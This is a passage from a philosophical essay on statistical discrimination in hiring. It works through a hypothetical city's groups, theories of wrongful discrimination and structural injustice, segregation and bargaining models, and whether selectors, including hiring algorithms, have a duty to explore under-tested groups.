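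The condition may be too strict, since people relied on aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. An employer could have good evidence that graduates of one college do better without knowing why. But when the record consists of a single case, bad luck is an obvious explanation, and the consultant has done nothing to rule it out.

The consultant's own choices kept the sample small, but that alone doesn't make his low estimate unreasonable. If his starting guess was reasonable, one failure supports an estimate of 33 per cent whether he stopped hiring Wekis or no more of them applied. Denrell showed that selectors who drop a group after a bad start underestimate it on average, but a particular selector can't tell from the record alone whether he has done so.

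The clearer fault is to become more confident as time passes without new evidence. A consultant who thinks that nothing has contradicted his low opinion of Wekis all year is forgetting that no Weki worked as a doctor that year. The hundredth employer would make the same mistake if he counted the ninety-nine earlier refusals as separate evidence against the applicant, because they all rest on one doctor's failure.

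Munton (2023) describes a related tension in *Lost in (Modal) Space*. Matching our beliefs to the evidence may help us know how things are but make it harder to learn how they could be. A consultant can know exactly what Wekis have done in Toma City's hospitals and still have no idea what they would do there if he hired them.

### Moral stakes and the evidence for a belief

Some philosophers hold that a belief needs more evidence when a mistake would wrong someone, a view known as moral encroachment. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, gives the example of believing that Jones is a janitor because most Salvadoreans at his school are janitors. In her view, this breaks a norm of good reasoning, whether or not it also breaks a moral one. The believer rules out other possibilities without enough justification, given how bad a mistake would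 be. The risk of such mistakes falls disproportionately on members of the group. Rima Basu and Sarah Moss defend related views.

For the Weki applicant, it matters which belief is in question. On the consultant's simple estimate she has a 67 per cent chance of failing, which is too low for him to believe outright that she would fail, whatever the stakes. But the same assumptions make it 99 per cent likely that Wekis in general are worse doctors than Aimas, because the record is ten Aima successes and one Weki failure. If he allows that all groups might share one success rate, the figure drops to 85 per cent. That might justify an everyday belief but not one that could shut a people out of medicine. By the hundredth refusal the stakes are higher but the evidence is the same, so a belief that was barely justified at the first refusal might no longer be.

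Evidentialists reply that only evidence and truth determine whether a belief is justified. Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), argues that we can explain what is morally wrong with such beliefs without letting moral stakes change the standard of evidence. An evidentialist could point out that the drop from 99 to 85 per cent has nothing to do with morality, and that the consultant was too confident because he overlooked a possibility. Marley (2023), in *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, also offers an alternative to Moss's explanation, which is that group statistics are unreliable.

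The evidentialist reply works well for a record of one. It doesn't help anyone criticise the belief of Coate and Loury's firms that fewer Rekus than Aimas have trained, because the firms have plenty of evidence for it. An evidentialist would have to accept that belief as justified and look for any wrong in what the firms do with it.

### Acting on an estimate without believing it

A careful consultant could avoid the dispute by claiming to believe nothing about Wekis. He estimates 41 per cent for the applicant and 91 per cent for the Aima, and he has one post to fill. He knows that he has tried only one Weki and that his estimate for the applicant might be far too low. Bolinger's objection concerns accepting a claim as true, so it doesn't apply to him.

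Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, consider judgements that someone is merely *likely* to have a trait that society looks down on. They argue that how morally bad an error would be can bear on estimates of probability too, so reluctance to make such judgements need not be irrational. The consultant in Toma City could have taken this into account because no evidence supports his starting guess of 50 per cent. If he had started every group at 90 per cent, and given that guess the weight of ten hires, one failure would have lowered his estimate for Wekis only to 82 per cent. He would not have held a low opinion of the applicant's people, but the Aima, at 95 per cent, would still have got the post.

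The consultant's reasoning about this one vacancy is hard to fault, but he can still mislead the applicant. Saying "Wekis don't do well as doctors here" presents a guess as a finding, whereas "we have tried only one" is accurate. If he is greedy and never tries another Weki, then over time he behaves just like someone convinced that they are worse, and his claim not to believe this becomes a weak defence. A consultant who used Thompson sampling would fit the claim slightly better, since he would pick a Weki about once in 78 vacancies, using the simple estimates and choosing only between these two groups. Whether the consultant owes Wekis more trials than that is a question about the duty to explore.

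### Where the accounts disagree

The table assumes that the consultant bears Wekis no ill will, reasons well from the record and gives the applicant's CV reasonable weight.

| Account | First refusal | Hundredth refusal | Refusal from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lippert-Rasmussen's information test | Treats her as an individual | Treats her as an individual | Treats her as an individual |
| Eidelson on respect | No wrong | No wrong | No wrong |
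| Arneson on prejudice | No wrong, if a faulty belief means a badly reasoned one | The same | No wrong |
| Hellman on demeaning treatment | No wrong | Wrong if Wekis now have low standing | No wrong, unless Wekis have low standing |
| Moreau on freedom | Wrong if being a Weki should never count | The same | The same |
| Lippert-Rasmussen on harm | Little or no wrong | Probably wrong | Depends on how many employers do it |
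| Hinsch on burdens | Perhaps unfair, but not discrimination | Wrong, as part of a practice | Depends on how many employers do it |
| Munton on accurate statistics | Faulty if he expects the record to hold for new Wekis | The same | No verdict |
| Bolinger on moral stakes | Faulty if he accepts that Wekis are worse without enough evidence | The same, but he needs more evidence | No verdict |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether an applicant's hundredth refusal differs morally from her first. It doesn't if a wrong depends on how a selector weighs the evidence about her, but it differs greatly if a wrong depends on what happens to her. Both views can be right, the first about the last employer and the second about employers taken together, but they lead to different remedies. On the first view, the applicant should ask the hundredth employer to read her CV more carefully, which may not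 help her if that employer has already read it.

Munton's and Bolinger's criticisms do not apply to a refusal from ignorance, because the consultant has no statistic about Wekis to misapply and need not accept anything about them. He also satisfies Lippert-Rasmussen's test, since he ignores nothing that he could reasonably find out. Yet he has the least reason to turn a Weki away in this version of the case. These views therefore imply, surprisingly, that a Weki whom every employer refuses because no Weki has ever been a doctor would have a stronger complaint if one had tried and failed.

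## Whether the resulting group hierarchy is unjust

If a hundred employers refuse to hire a Weki as a doctor, she may conclude that none of them wronged her and still object to the resulting pattern, in which Wekis in her city never become doctors. Several philosophers have tried to explain how such a pattern can be unjust when none of the choices behind it is wrong on its own. A model of housing shows how far a pattern can depart from what anyone intended.

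### Separation that nobody wanted

Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) places 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Each stands for a resident who wants at least half of his eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of his own kind. At the start, 26 residents are dissatisfied. They take turns moving to the nearest spot that suits them, which leaves some previously satisfied residents dissatisfied. After two rounds everyone is satisfied, and the line consists of six solid blocks of about twelve residents each. The residents wanted at least 50 per cent of their neighbours to be like themselves and end up with 81.5 per cent. Thirty of the 70 have no neighbours of the other kind, although alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

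Even residents who prefer mixed neighbourhoods may end up segregated. *Tipping and Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2016) describes a model in which everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood, yet complete segregation still appears almost all of the time. The segregation lasts because segregated areas are less likely than others to tip into a different pattern.

Schelling concluded that observers usually can't infer people's motives from such patterns, and the same is true of the consultant's hires in Toma City. But sorting by learning differs from Schelling's process in several ways that matter morally. Schelling's residents care about their neighbours' group for its own sake, while the consultant cares only about filling jobs and treats group as evidence. The residents know who lives where, so more information would not change what they do, whereas the consultant favours Aimas partly because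 he has hardly tried anyone else. The residents also move themselves, and each ends up somewhere he finds acceptable, but Rekus do not choose to be janitors. Finally, a block of stars is no better to live in than a block of zeros, while most people would rather be a doctor than a janitor.

Arneson thinks mild preferences like those of Schelling's residents are probably "not wrong at all", but that the resulting segregation could still justify a law against housing discrimination. In his example, white families are rich and educated, black families are poor and uneducated, and children learn a great deal from neighbours whose parents are educated. Black children then lose much more from segregation than white children gain, and preventing that loss may be reason enough for the law.

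A critic might reply that choices which together do so much harm must be wrong. Arneson answers that a single choice may make no difference. If cooperation does good only when a thousand people take part, and fewer than a thousand will, one more refusal makes nobody worse off.

### A label that decides who gets more

Schelling's model explains separation but not inequality. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, reviews a family of models, including those in her book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), in which a visible but meaningless label leaves one group with more than another. In the basic model, a bargaining game, two people divide 10 units, and each demands 3, 5 or 7. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The table gives the Aima's share first.

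| | Reku demands 3 | Reku demands 5 | Reku demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aima demands 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 |
| Aima demands 5 | 5 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Aima demands 7 | 7 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Suppose first that people can't tell the groups apart. If everyone demands 5, nobody gains by changing, since someone who demanded 7 would get nothing and someone who demanded 3 would get only 3. The other stable outcome is a mixture in which 43 per cent demand 3 and 57 per cent demand 7. A demand for 7 then succeeds 43 per cent of the time, so people who make it get 3 on average, the same as people who demand 3. Everyone does worse in this mixture than with equal shares, and populations whose members copy whatever works usually end up with everyone demanding 5.

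If people can see each other's group, they can make one demand of Aimas and another of Rekus. Three conventions between the groups are then stable: both demand 5, Aimas demand 7 and Rekus 3, or the reverse. The unequal conventions waste nothing, because group membership determines who demands less.

A few chance encounters can decide which convention wins. Suppose a Reku remembers ten dealings with Aimas, of whom two demanded 3, three demanded 5 and five demanded 7. On that record, she can expect to earn 3 by demanding 3, 2.5 by demanding 5 and 1.4 by demanding 7, so she demands 3. An Aima remembers ten Rekus, of whom six demanded 3, two demanded 5 and two demanded 7. Her expected earnings are 3, 4 and 4.2, so she demands 7. Their demands give other Rekus more reason to demand 3 and other Aimas more reason to demand 7. If two of the five Aimas who demanded 7 had demanded 5 instead, the Reku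 would have done best by demanding 5, and the groups might have settled on equal shares.

Unlike Participant 153, these people have learned something true about each other. They also can't fix the arrangement individually. An Aima who lowers her demand to 5 while Rekus still demand 3 loses 2 units without benefiting anyone. A Reku who raises hers to 5 gets nothing from an Aima who still demands 7. The consultant, by contrast, could start hiring Reku doctors tomorrow without losing anything.

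Small differences between the groups can affect which one gets more. If Aimas are 90 per cent of the city and people meet at random, a Reku meets an Aima nine times in ten, while an Aima meets a Reku one time in ten. Rekus therefore learn much faster how to deal with the other group. In many versions of the model they settle on the safe demand of 3, and the Aimas gradually learn to take advantage of it. A group with something to fall back on when bargaining fails also tends to do better, because it loses less by holding out. In one of O'Connor's models, a group that does well now has a better fallback later, and one group always ends up permanently ahead. But if people can change their label, the unequal conventions collapse, since anyone who keeps getting 3 can join the group that gets 7.

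The models differ in how common they predict inequality will be. In an early model that O'Connor reports, two groups reached equal shares more often than not. In *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, Cochran and O'Connor (2019) found that conventions giving people unequal rewards for equal contributions were much more likely to emerge than fair ones.

A more serious doubt is that the people in these models care only about their own share, whereas O'Connor notes that laboratory players of this game nearly always demand half. *Pre-existing fairness concerns restrict the cultural evolution and generalization of inequitable norms* describes an experiment in which a sense of fairness limited the spread of unequal conventions among 326 Swiss schoolchildren, who were divided arbitrarily into triangles and circles. A sense of fairness may protect people who are dividing money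 or sweets, but it gives less protection when they are dividing roles, because nobody can split a doctor's post in half. In O'Connor's other models, two people must do different jobs and one job is better. A label such as sex can settle who does which, and one group then always gets the better job.

Arneson ties discrimination closely to prejudice, but he also objects to a segregating convention that involves none. He imagines a society like the American South under Jim Crow, the system of enforced racial segregation, but without racial hostility. Employers keep black workers in menial jobs only because each employer gains by following the custom. Arneson doesn't count this as wrongful discrimination, but he says the employers harm people unfairly, and he compares them to a cartel that extracts more than it could in a competitive market. Unlike a cartel, the Aimas who demand 7 have made no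 agreement, but the convention gives them much the same advantage. The comparison doesn't fit the consultant, who gains nothing by keeping Rekus out of medicine.

### How separation causes disadvantage

Arneson's argument for a housing law is also hard to apply to Toma City. It depends on segregation harming some children more than it benefits others, and he argues that the state should act the same way whether the harmed children were all one colour or a mixture. In Toma City the number of doctors' posts is fixed, so an Aima gains each post that a Reku loses. To object on Arneson's grounds, the Rekus would have to show that concentrating the losses in one group does additional harm.

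In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), Elizabeth Anderson argues that segregation, in jobs and social roles as well as housing, is a principal cause of racial inequality in the United States. People often hear about vacancies, courses and loans from people they know, so a group that holds the good jobs passes on opportunities to its own members without having to shut anyone else out. Outsiders who see another group stuck in bad jobs tend to blame that group's character. Officials who come mostly from one group also know little about other groups' problems and have little need to answer to those groups, which Anderson considers a failure of democracy.

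None of this can happen in the hiring game, where a Reku's chance of success stays at 90 per cent. In a real city, Aima children, unlike Reku children, would grow up among doctors who could explain how to enter the profession. Sharing this knowledge does not use it up, so Rekus could lose much more from the separation than Aimas gain, which is the additional damage that Arneson's argument depends on.

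Anderson's claim is about what segregation usually causes, and separate groups could in principle have equal access to everything important. The philosopher Tommie Shelby objects that black Americans may have good reasons to live among one another, and that a just society would improve their neighbourhoods without requiring them to integrate. This objection is stronger for neighbourhoods than for jobs, because a Reku may prefer Reku neighbours without preferring to work as a hospital cleaner.

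In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can wrong people by subordinating them, as well as by restricting their freedom. Roughly, a group is subordinate if its members have less power and authority than others in many areas of life, people give them less consideration and more blame, stereotypes make this seem natural, and institutions suit other groups' needs better than theirs.

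This account doesn't require an unjust past, so it is useful for judging groups that started out equal. Some of its conditions could appear quickly in Toma City. Doctors give orders to janitors in a hospital, and Participant 153 already saw Rekus as neither warm nor competent. But a group can be absent from one profession without being subordinate. If Rekus ran the courts and the newspapers, few people would say that their absence from medicine made them subordinate. Sorting across all twenty of the game's occupations comes closer to the subordination Moreau describes.

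Reforming how the city treats janitors would certainly help. A sceptic may say this treatment is the real fault, since just as many people would be despised if janitors were drawn equally from all four groups. But sorting by group can also harm Rekus who aren't janitors, because people who learn to associate Rekus with low-status work may look down on a Reku whatever her job. She can't leave her group the way a janitor can go home at the end of the day or find other work.

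### Injustice without a culprit

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young tells the story of Sandy, a single mother whose building is about to become expensive flats. She finds nothing affordable near her work and spends her savings on a car so that she can live further away. When she finally finds a flat, she can't pay the deposit. The landlords and agents she deals with act lawfully, and some are kind to her, yet she and her children may become homeless.

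Young calls it structural injustice when social processes expose large groups of people to domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power over them or a wide range of opportunities. Many people contribute to these processes while pursuing their own permissible aims. The Rekus would be victims of structural injustice if hiring across the city confined them to bad jobs. Being shut out of only one profession would probably not be enough.

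Young thinks everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they are not to blame. How much a person should do depends on factors such as power and privilege. In Toma City, the mayor could do the most, since he can change the selection rule, and Aima doctors have reason to help because they benefit from the rule. More controversially, Young thinks the victims share the responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change.

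In *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, Estlund (2020) asks how something can be wrong if there are no culprits. He points out that a natural disaster could leave a society in the same condition as a long series of human choices. Suppose a flood destroyed the schools in the Reku district, and for a generation only Aimas could qualify as doctors. The Rekus would have suffered a misfortune, but they would have nobody to resent for the flood itself. The distribution of jobs alone therefore can't justify resentment. Anyone who thinks the consultant's city wrongs the Rekus must find a culprit, explain how there can be a wrong without one, or accept that the city's condition is bad but not unjust.

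Culprits may be easier to find than Young's story suggests. Estlund notes that Young clears the people Sandy meets of wrongdoing but says less about officials and voters, who might have neglected a duty to provide housing. Estlund quotes Anderson as writing, "Once everyone has done everything justice requires of them, the world is just." On this view, a segregated city is unjust only if somebody has failed to do what justice required.

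In *Rage Against the Machine*, Collins defends the idea of a wrong without a culprit. She argues that a social structure is an object made up of people in roles, as a machine is made up of parts, and not merely a distribution that might have had any cause. The structure survives when new people take over the roles. Resentment towards it can serve the usual purposes of blame, such as protesting and helping people reach a shared understanding of what is wrong. Collins can therefore explain why the Rekus might resent the city's hiring system but not a flood, which isn't made up of people in roles. She denies that this justifies anger whenever it is useful, because she counts only the purposes that belong to blame. Even so, one can accept that protest against a system makes sense and still doubt that the system has wronged anyone.

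In Toma City this dispute matters mainly for the early years. After a handful of hires, nobody could reasonably be expected to notice that the Rekus were falling behind. Once the city can count who holds which jobs, the mayor can change the rule without losing any successful hires, and he is to blame in the ordinary way if he doesn't. Before anyone could have noticed, it seems more natural to call the outcome bad than unjust. The Rekus would still have a claim to have it corrected, much as flood victims have a claim to help.

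### When there is no earlier injustice to build on

On some accounts, a choice is unjust because it adds to earlier wrongs. Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty not to compound injustice. One of her examples is an insurer that charges a woman more because her partner beats her. By treating the abuse as a reason to charge her more, the insurer adds a loss to the wrong she has already suffered, even though it did not abuse her and abused women may make more claims. Hellman thinks the insurer has a reason not to do this, though other reasons can outweigh it.

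The duty would apply to Coate and Loury's firms if Rekus had trained less because the city had unjustly neglected their schools. But the Rekus start out equal to everyone else, with no unjust past. If the first hire was not unjust, the second can't compound an injustice. If the second was not unjust either, the third can't compound one, and so on to the fortieth. Nuti's *Towards a Pluralistic Account of Structural Injustice* distinguishes kinds of structural injustice by the role of unjust history in forming them. Toma City is the extreme case, in which unjust history has no role.

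The duty can therefore apply only if some other principle explains how the first injustice arises. That principle could be Mogensen's view that judging people by traits such as race is a minor wrong in itself. His view covers only judgements about merit, and the consultant makes none at the first vacancy, when he has no reason to prefer anyone and picks at random. If an Aima succeeds, the consultant may pass over a Reku for the second vacancy because he thinks Rekus less likely to do well. On Mogensen's view, that is when the minor wrongs begin.

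Mogensen uses two examples to show how such wrongs become serious as part of a pattern. In the first, adapted from Derek Parfit, many people each turn a dial once, raising the electric current through a victim by too little for him to feel. Together they cause him agony, and each seems to have acted wrongly. The second is Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage, in which no single wire would stop the bird from leaving.

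On his account, an act must already be an injustice before it can count as part of oppression. The principle about judging merit therefore matters a great deal for identical groups, because it explains how oppression can build up from a fair start. But the principle is harder to accept because it applies just as much to accurate judgements. Mogensen accepts, for instance, that insurers are slightly unfair to a careful young man when they charge him more because men drive more dangerously.

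The hires in Toma City make a difference individually, so the case avoids some philosophers' doubt that acts can do harm together if no single act makes a difference. But the size of that difference shrinks quickly. Under Thompson sampling with a flat starting belief, the first Aima success raises the Aimas' chance of getting the next job by 15 percentage points. The tenth success in a row raises it by less than 2 points, and the fortieth by less than a fifth of a point. The early hires do most to shut the Rekus out, but nobody could have objected to them at the time, and the later hires, which are easier to criticise, add almost nothing. A critic who judges each hire only by its own effect will therefore have trouble finding the injustice, which is a good reason to judge the series as a whole.

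Another possible principle is that selectors should choose equally from groups they know to be equal. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) examine when a selection rule should give every group the same selection rate. They find it most natural to require equal rates only when differences in the groups' measured qualifications come from social injustice or measurement error. The consultant's records resemble measurement error because they make equal groups look different, so this principle would justify equal rates even without past injustice. But after finding two counterexamples, Hertweck and colleagues reject the principle as a universal rule and conclude that the origin of the differences can't settle the question alone.

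Moreau's and Young's accounts could also explain the first injustice. If the Rekus became subordinate or lost most of their opportunities, the city would be unjust even though no earlier hire had been. Hellman's duty would apply from then on, because later selectors would be adding to an existing injustice. It is a weak objection that nobody could name the exact hire that made the city unjust, since nobody can name the exact hour at which a child becomes an adult either.

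### Three versions of the city

Three versions of Toma City show how these accounts differ. In the first, Aimas are cardiologists and Rekus are surgeons, with equal pay, power and respect. In the second, one group holds all the best jobs for a generation, and then a different group takes over. In the third, Aimas have been doctors and Rekus have been janitors for as long as anyone can remember. The table covers cases in which selectors bear no group ill will and judge candidates partly by group.

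| Account | Equal jobs, kept separate | Unequal jobs that change hands each generation | Unequal jobs that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arneson on harm | No objection | Objection if the sorting costs some people more than it gains others | The same |
| Anderson on segregation | Objection if separation leads to unequal access or power | Objection while one group controls access | Unjust |
| Moreau on subordination | No subordination | Possible within a generation | Very likely |
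| Young on structure | No injustice | Unjust to those whom it deprives of opportunities | The same, in every generation |
| Hellman on compounding | Nothing to compound | Depends on whether the earlier disadvantage was unjust | The same |
| Mogensen on accumulated wrongs | Minor wrongs | Minor wrongs, or serious ones if they amount to oppression | Serious wrongs |

Arneson describes a world much like the city of cardiologists and surgeons. People there keep to their own nationality, religion, sex and age group, and he thinks none of them need be discriminating wrongfully. If the separation has no bad effects, it is hard to say whom it wrongs. Anderson would doubt that the jobs could stay equal for long. Her doubt is reasonable, but it is a prediction that the city could test by tracking pay and promotions.

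The city where jobs rotate among the groups raises the question of whether groups or individuals have the complaint. Over four generations, each group has one turn at the top, so the groups are equal over that period. But a Reku who spends her life as a janitor gets nothing from her great-granddaughter's career in medicine. Young's account implies that she has a complaint during her own lifetime. A theory concerned only with permanent castes would have more difficulty explaining her complaint, although the rotation should at least make it harder for people to believe that Rekus are naturally unfit to be doctors.

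When the jobs remain unequal, the inequality between the groups doesn't even out over generations. Reku children grow up with fewer contacts and less reason to train, so a selector who prefers an Aima could eventually be right about who will do the job better. Hellman's duty is meant to cover accurate judgements like this, but it helps the Reku applicant only if the sorting that disadvantaged her was itself unjust.

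## Whether selectors have a duty to explore, and who pays

If the consultant's fault is that he stopped trying Rekus, the remedy is to try more of them. How many more depends on how much he could still learn, and some selection rules adjust the number as results come in.

### A bonus for missing evidence

One of these is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus to each group's success rate. The bonus is larger for groups the selector has tried less often. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes the principle as optimism under uncertainty. The selector assumes the best plausible case for every option and picks the option whose best case is highest.

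Suppose the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of hires from the group so far.

| | Aimas | Wekis |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | 30 | 4 |
| Successes | 27 | 3 |
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Bonus | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.08 | 1.25 |

A greedy selector would hire an Aima, but this one hires a Weki. If the Weki succeeds, the group's total stays at about 1.25 (it can exceed 1 because it only ranks the groups), and the next job also goes to a Weki. If the Weki fails, the total drops to 1.05 and the next job goes to an Aima. The Aimas' bonus then shrinks with each Aima hired, so if Aimas keep succeeding nine times in ten, the Wekis get another chance after about 17 more vacancies. In the standard version of the rule, the bonus also grows slowly with the total number of hires, so the selector never drops a group for good.

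### Résumé screening at a large firm

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tried a version of this rule on 88,666 applications for business and data analysis jobs at a Fortune 500 company, received between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés alone, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

Li and colleagues compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms, which they first trained on interview results from 2016 and 2017. The first, a greedy algorithm, estimates each applicant's chance of getting the job if interviewed and picks those with the highest estimates. The second explores by adding a bonus that is larger the more an applicant differs from the people in its data. The bonus depends on everything the firm recorded, so an applicant can earn it with a rare degree or work history, or by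 belonging to a small ethnic group. Each algorithm then chose as many interviewees as the recruiters did from January 2018 to April 2019, and Li and colleagues updated both as results came in.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4 per cent | 34 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Greedy algorithm | 4.2 per cent | 41 per cent | 32 per cent (estimate) |
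| Exploring algorithm | 24.3 per cent | 38 per cent | 27 per cent (estimate) |

About 13 per cent of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. They made up nearly twice that share of the applicants the exploring algorithm selected, although nobody had programmed it to increase diversity.

The last column contains estimates because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done if they had been. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. First, they looked only at people the firm had interviewed and compared the top half of each ranking. Of those whom only the exploring algorithm ranked in the top half, 17 per cent got jobs, compared with 6 per cent of those whom only a model of the recruiters' preferences ranked there.

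The estimates in the table come from a second method, which uses the results of interviewed applicants to infer how similar applicants without interviews would have done. It works if the recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. That is plausible, because the data contain much the same standardised information the recruiters used.

The third method relies on the random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were more lenient than others. Some applicants got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these, 8.5 per cent of those with high scores from the exploring algorithm got jobs, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with low scores. The difference is in the same direction as the other results, but it is smaller than its margin of error.

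All three methods count an applicant as a success if the firm makes an offer and the applicant accepts it. If the firm's interviewers undervalue a group, this measure of success will too.

The exploring algorithm and the greedy one both beat the recruiters, so most of the improvement probably came from better prediction, and comparing only with recruiters can hide a loss from exploring. The exploring algorithm produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the greedy one. The estimates are too noisy to be sure of that difference, and it had disappeared by the end of the period.

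Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned much in those 16 months, so they also ran simulations. In one, Black applicants improved until all of them would have got the job. The exploring algorithm detected this much sooner, because the greedy one rarely chose Black applicants and so had few results to learn from. When a minority group's quality fell, the exploring algorithm chose far fewer of its members. A group that benefits from exploration therefore gets a chance to build a record, but no guaranteed share of later selections.

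### Paying firms to explore

A company that conducts thousands of interviews can use what it learns from them. The firms in Komiyama and Noda's model hire once and leave the market, so only later firms benefit from an experiment. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose that the government pay for such experiments.

Under their first scheme, a firm that hires a candidate receives the difference between the candidate's highest plausible skill and predicted skill. In the earlier example, firms underestimated the minority's θ at 0.4, so they predicted a skill of only 2.8 for a minority candidate with an x of 7. If the data are consistent with a θ as high as 1.2, her highest plausible skill is 8.4 and the firm receives 5.6 for hiring her. A majority candidate with an x of 3 has a predicted skill of 3, and the firm might receive only 0.3 for hiring him because firms can estimate the majority's θ more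 precisely. The firm now does better by hiring the minority candidate, whose true expected skill is 7.

The government's payments shrink as data accumulate. Their total grows roughly as the square root of the number of firms, so four times as many firms cost only about twice as much. But the payments never stop entirely, which makes the scheme harder to defend politically and more expensive to run.

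Their hybrid scheme ends the subsidy once the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the ordinary variation between candidates. After that, firms hire outstanding minority candidates without a subsidy and continue to learn from them. The total cost then hardly grows with the number of firms. In simulations of 1,000 firms, the hybrid cost much less than the permanent subsidy and lost slightly less skill.

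Raghavan and colleagues likewise proved that a greedy selector does almost as well as any other if its cases vary enough. The hybrid scheme would therefore not work in Toma City, where candidates differ only by group.

Komiyama and Noda's other remedy is an interview quota, the Rooney Rule, which originally required teams in America's National Football League to interview ethnic-minority candidates for senior jobs. In the model, each firm interviews two finalists, one from each group, and learns something about them that their CVs don't reveal. A minority candidate can then make up for a low estimate by interviewing well. This prevents firms from underestimating the minority indefinitely, though it works quickly only if interviews are informative.

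The quota can exclude a stronger candidate even when firms read every application correctly. With ten majority candidates and one from the minority, the two strongest on paper both come from the majority in nine vacancies out of eleven, and the quota then denies the second an interview. This loss recurs for as long as the quota lasts. In the simulations, firms lost more skill under a permanent quota than with no intervention. They lost less skill under a quota that ended after 100 hires, which also made hiring fairer. Komiyama and Noda conclude that affirmative action works best against this kind of error when it is temporary.

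### The argument for a duty to explore

These results suggest that exploration is often worthwhile, but not that an employer owes it to anyone. As Creel and Hellman argued, nobody has a general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. A duty to explore would have to come from the interests of the people the selector neglects.

The best argument for a duty to explore starts from the consultant's control over the evidence. Rekus can't build a record as doctors unless somebody hires them. The consultant can easily do that, and his ignorance does them serious harm if it lasts. We expect a driver who is reversing to look behind the car, even if there is probably nobody there, because looking is easy and a mistake would be serious. Similarly, knowing nothing about Reku doctors is a poor excuse if the consultant could easily have found out. Turning a Weki away because no Weki has ever been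 a doctor may therefore be wrong even if the consultant used all the information he had, because he should have gathered more. Several accounts of discrimination give no grounds for objecting to that decision.

Lawyers and computer scientists have discussed a similar duty for companies that use predictive models. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), some have argued that firms should take minimal steps to look for a less discriminatory model, since they can sometimes find one that is just as accurate. How much a firm must spend on the search is unsettled. The comparison is imperfect because a firm can do much of this searching with data it already has, whereas the consultant can learn about Reku doctors only by giving them posts that other people want.

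The duty also applies only where selectors are ignorant. The firms in Coate and Loury's model already know how many Rekus have trained, so they would learn nothing by hiring a few with ambiguous test results.

The duty to explore is also weaker when other people would bear the risk. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) discusses this problem in medicine, where exploration can conflict with a doctor's obligation to give each patient the best available treatment. Some groups may also bear more than their share of the burden. But giving everyone the treatment that currently looks best slows learning, which is unfair to groups that doctors know little about. A hospital that hires a qualified Reku takes a much smaller risk than one that tries an unproven drug, though its patients might still want her to be supervised.

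### What exploration costs

If the groups are identical, exploration doesn't reduce the expected number of successes. If Aimas succeed 90 per cent of the time and Rekus 80 per cent, giving Rekus 100 places that would have gone to Aimas means about ten fewer successes. The consultant doesn't know in advance which case he is in, and his low estimate for a group he has never tried can lead him to greatly overestimate the loss.

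He can limit the cost by watching the results. The third column of the table shows roughly how many Rekus he must hire to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that they do worse, assuming he already knows that the Aimas' rate is 90 per cent.

| Rekus' true success rate | Cost of 100 places | Reku hires needed to detect the gap | Successes lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0 | no gap to detect | 0 |
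| 85 per cent | 5 | 315 | 16 |
| 80 per cent | 10 | 85 | 9 |
| 70 per cent | 20 | 24 | 5 |
| 50 per cent | 40 | 7 | 3 |

A large gap shows up after a few hires, so little is lost in finding it. A small gap takes a long time to detect, and an experiment with no limit could lose many successes. If the consultant sets aside at most 100 places and stops early if the results are clearly bad, he will lose about ten successes at worst. If Rekus turn out to succeed 95 per cent of the time, he gains five successes and knows whom to hire in future.

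Ten failed cashiers are much less serious than ten failed surgeons, so what counts as an acceptable cost depends on the job.

Too small a trial may be worse for Rekus than none, because a selector may treat one failure as proof. Suppose Rekus have a true success rate of 90 per cent, and a consultant who starts out treating every possible rate as equally likely tries one of them. There is a one in ten chance that the Reku fails, which lowers the consultant's estimate for the group from 50 to 33 per cent. If he commits in advance to ten trials, the chance that his estimate ends up below 50 per cent is about one in 7,000. The managers at the American retailer who cut back on hiring Black workers after a bad start had made no such commitment. If employers have a duty to explore, they should therefore have to commit to a reasonable number of trials before seeing the first result.

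### One employer or the state

Few managers hire enough people to run 85 trials themselves, but a company as large as the American retailer could divide the trials among its managers and use the results for years. A duty to explore is therefore more reasonable for a large employer, or for the supplier of a system that many employers share, than for a shop with three staff.

When an employer explores, its competitors can use what it learns. If one hospital has ten fewer successes while finding out how Rekus perform, every other hospital that sees the results learns the same thing without that loss. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) studies selectors who benefit from other people's exploration. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users of a system impose on the current user. Since later employers and applicants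 get much of the benefit, it is fairer for taxpayers to share the cost than for the first hospital to bear all of it.

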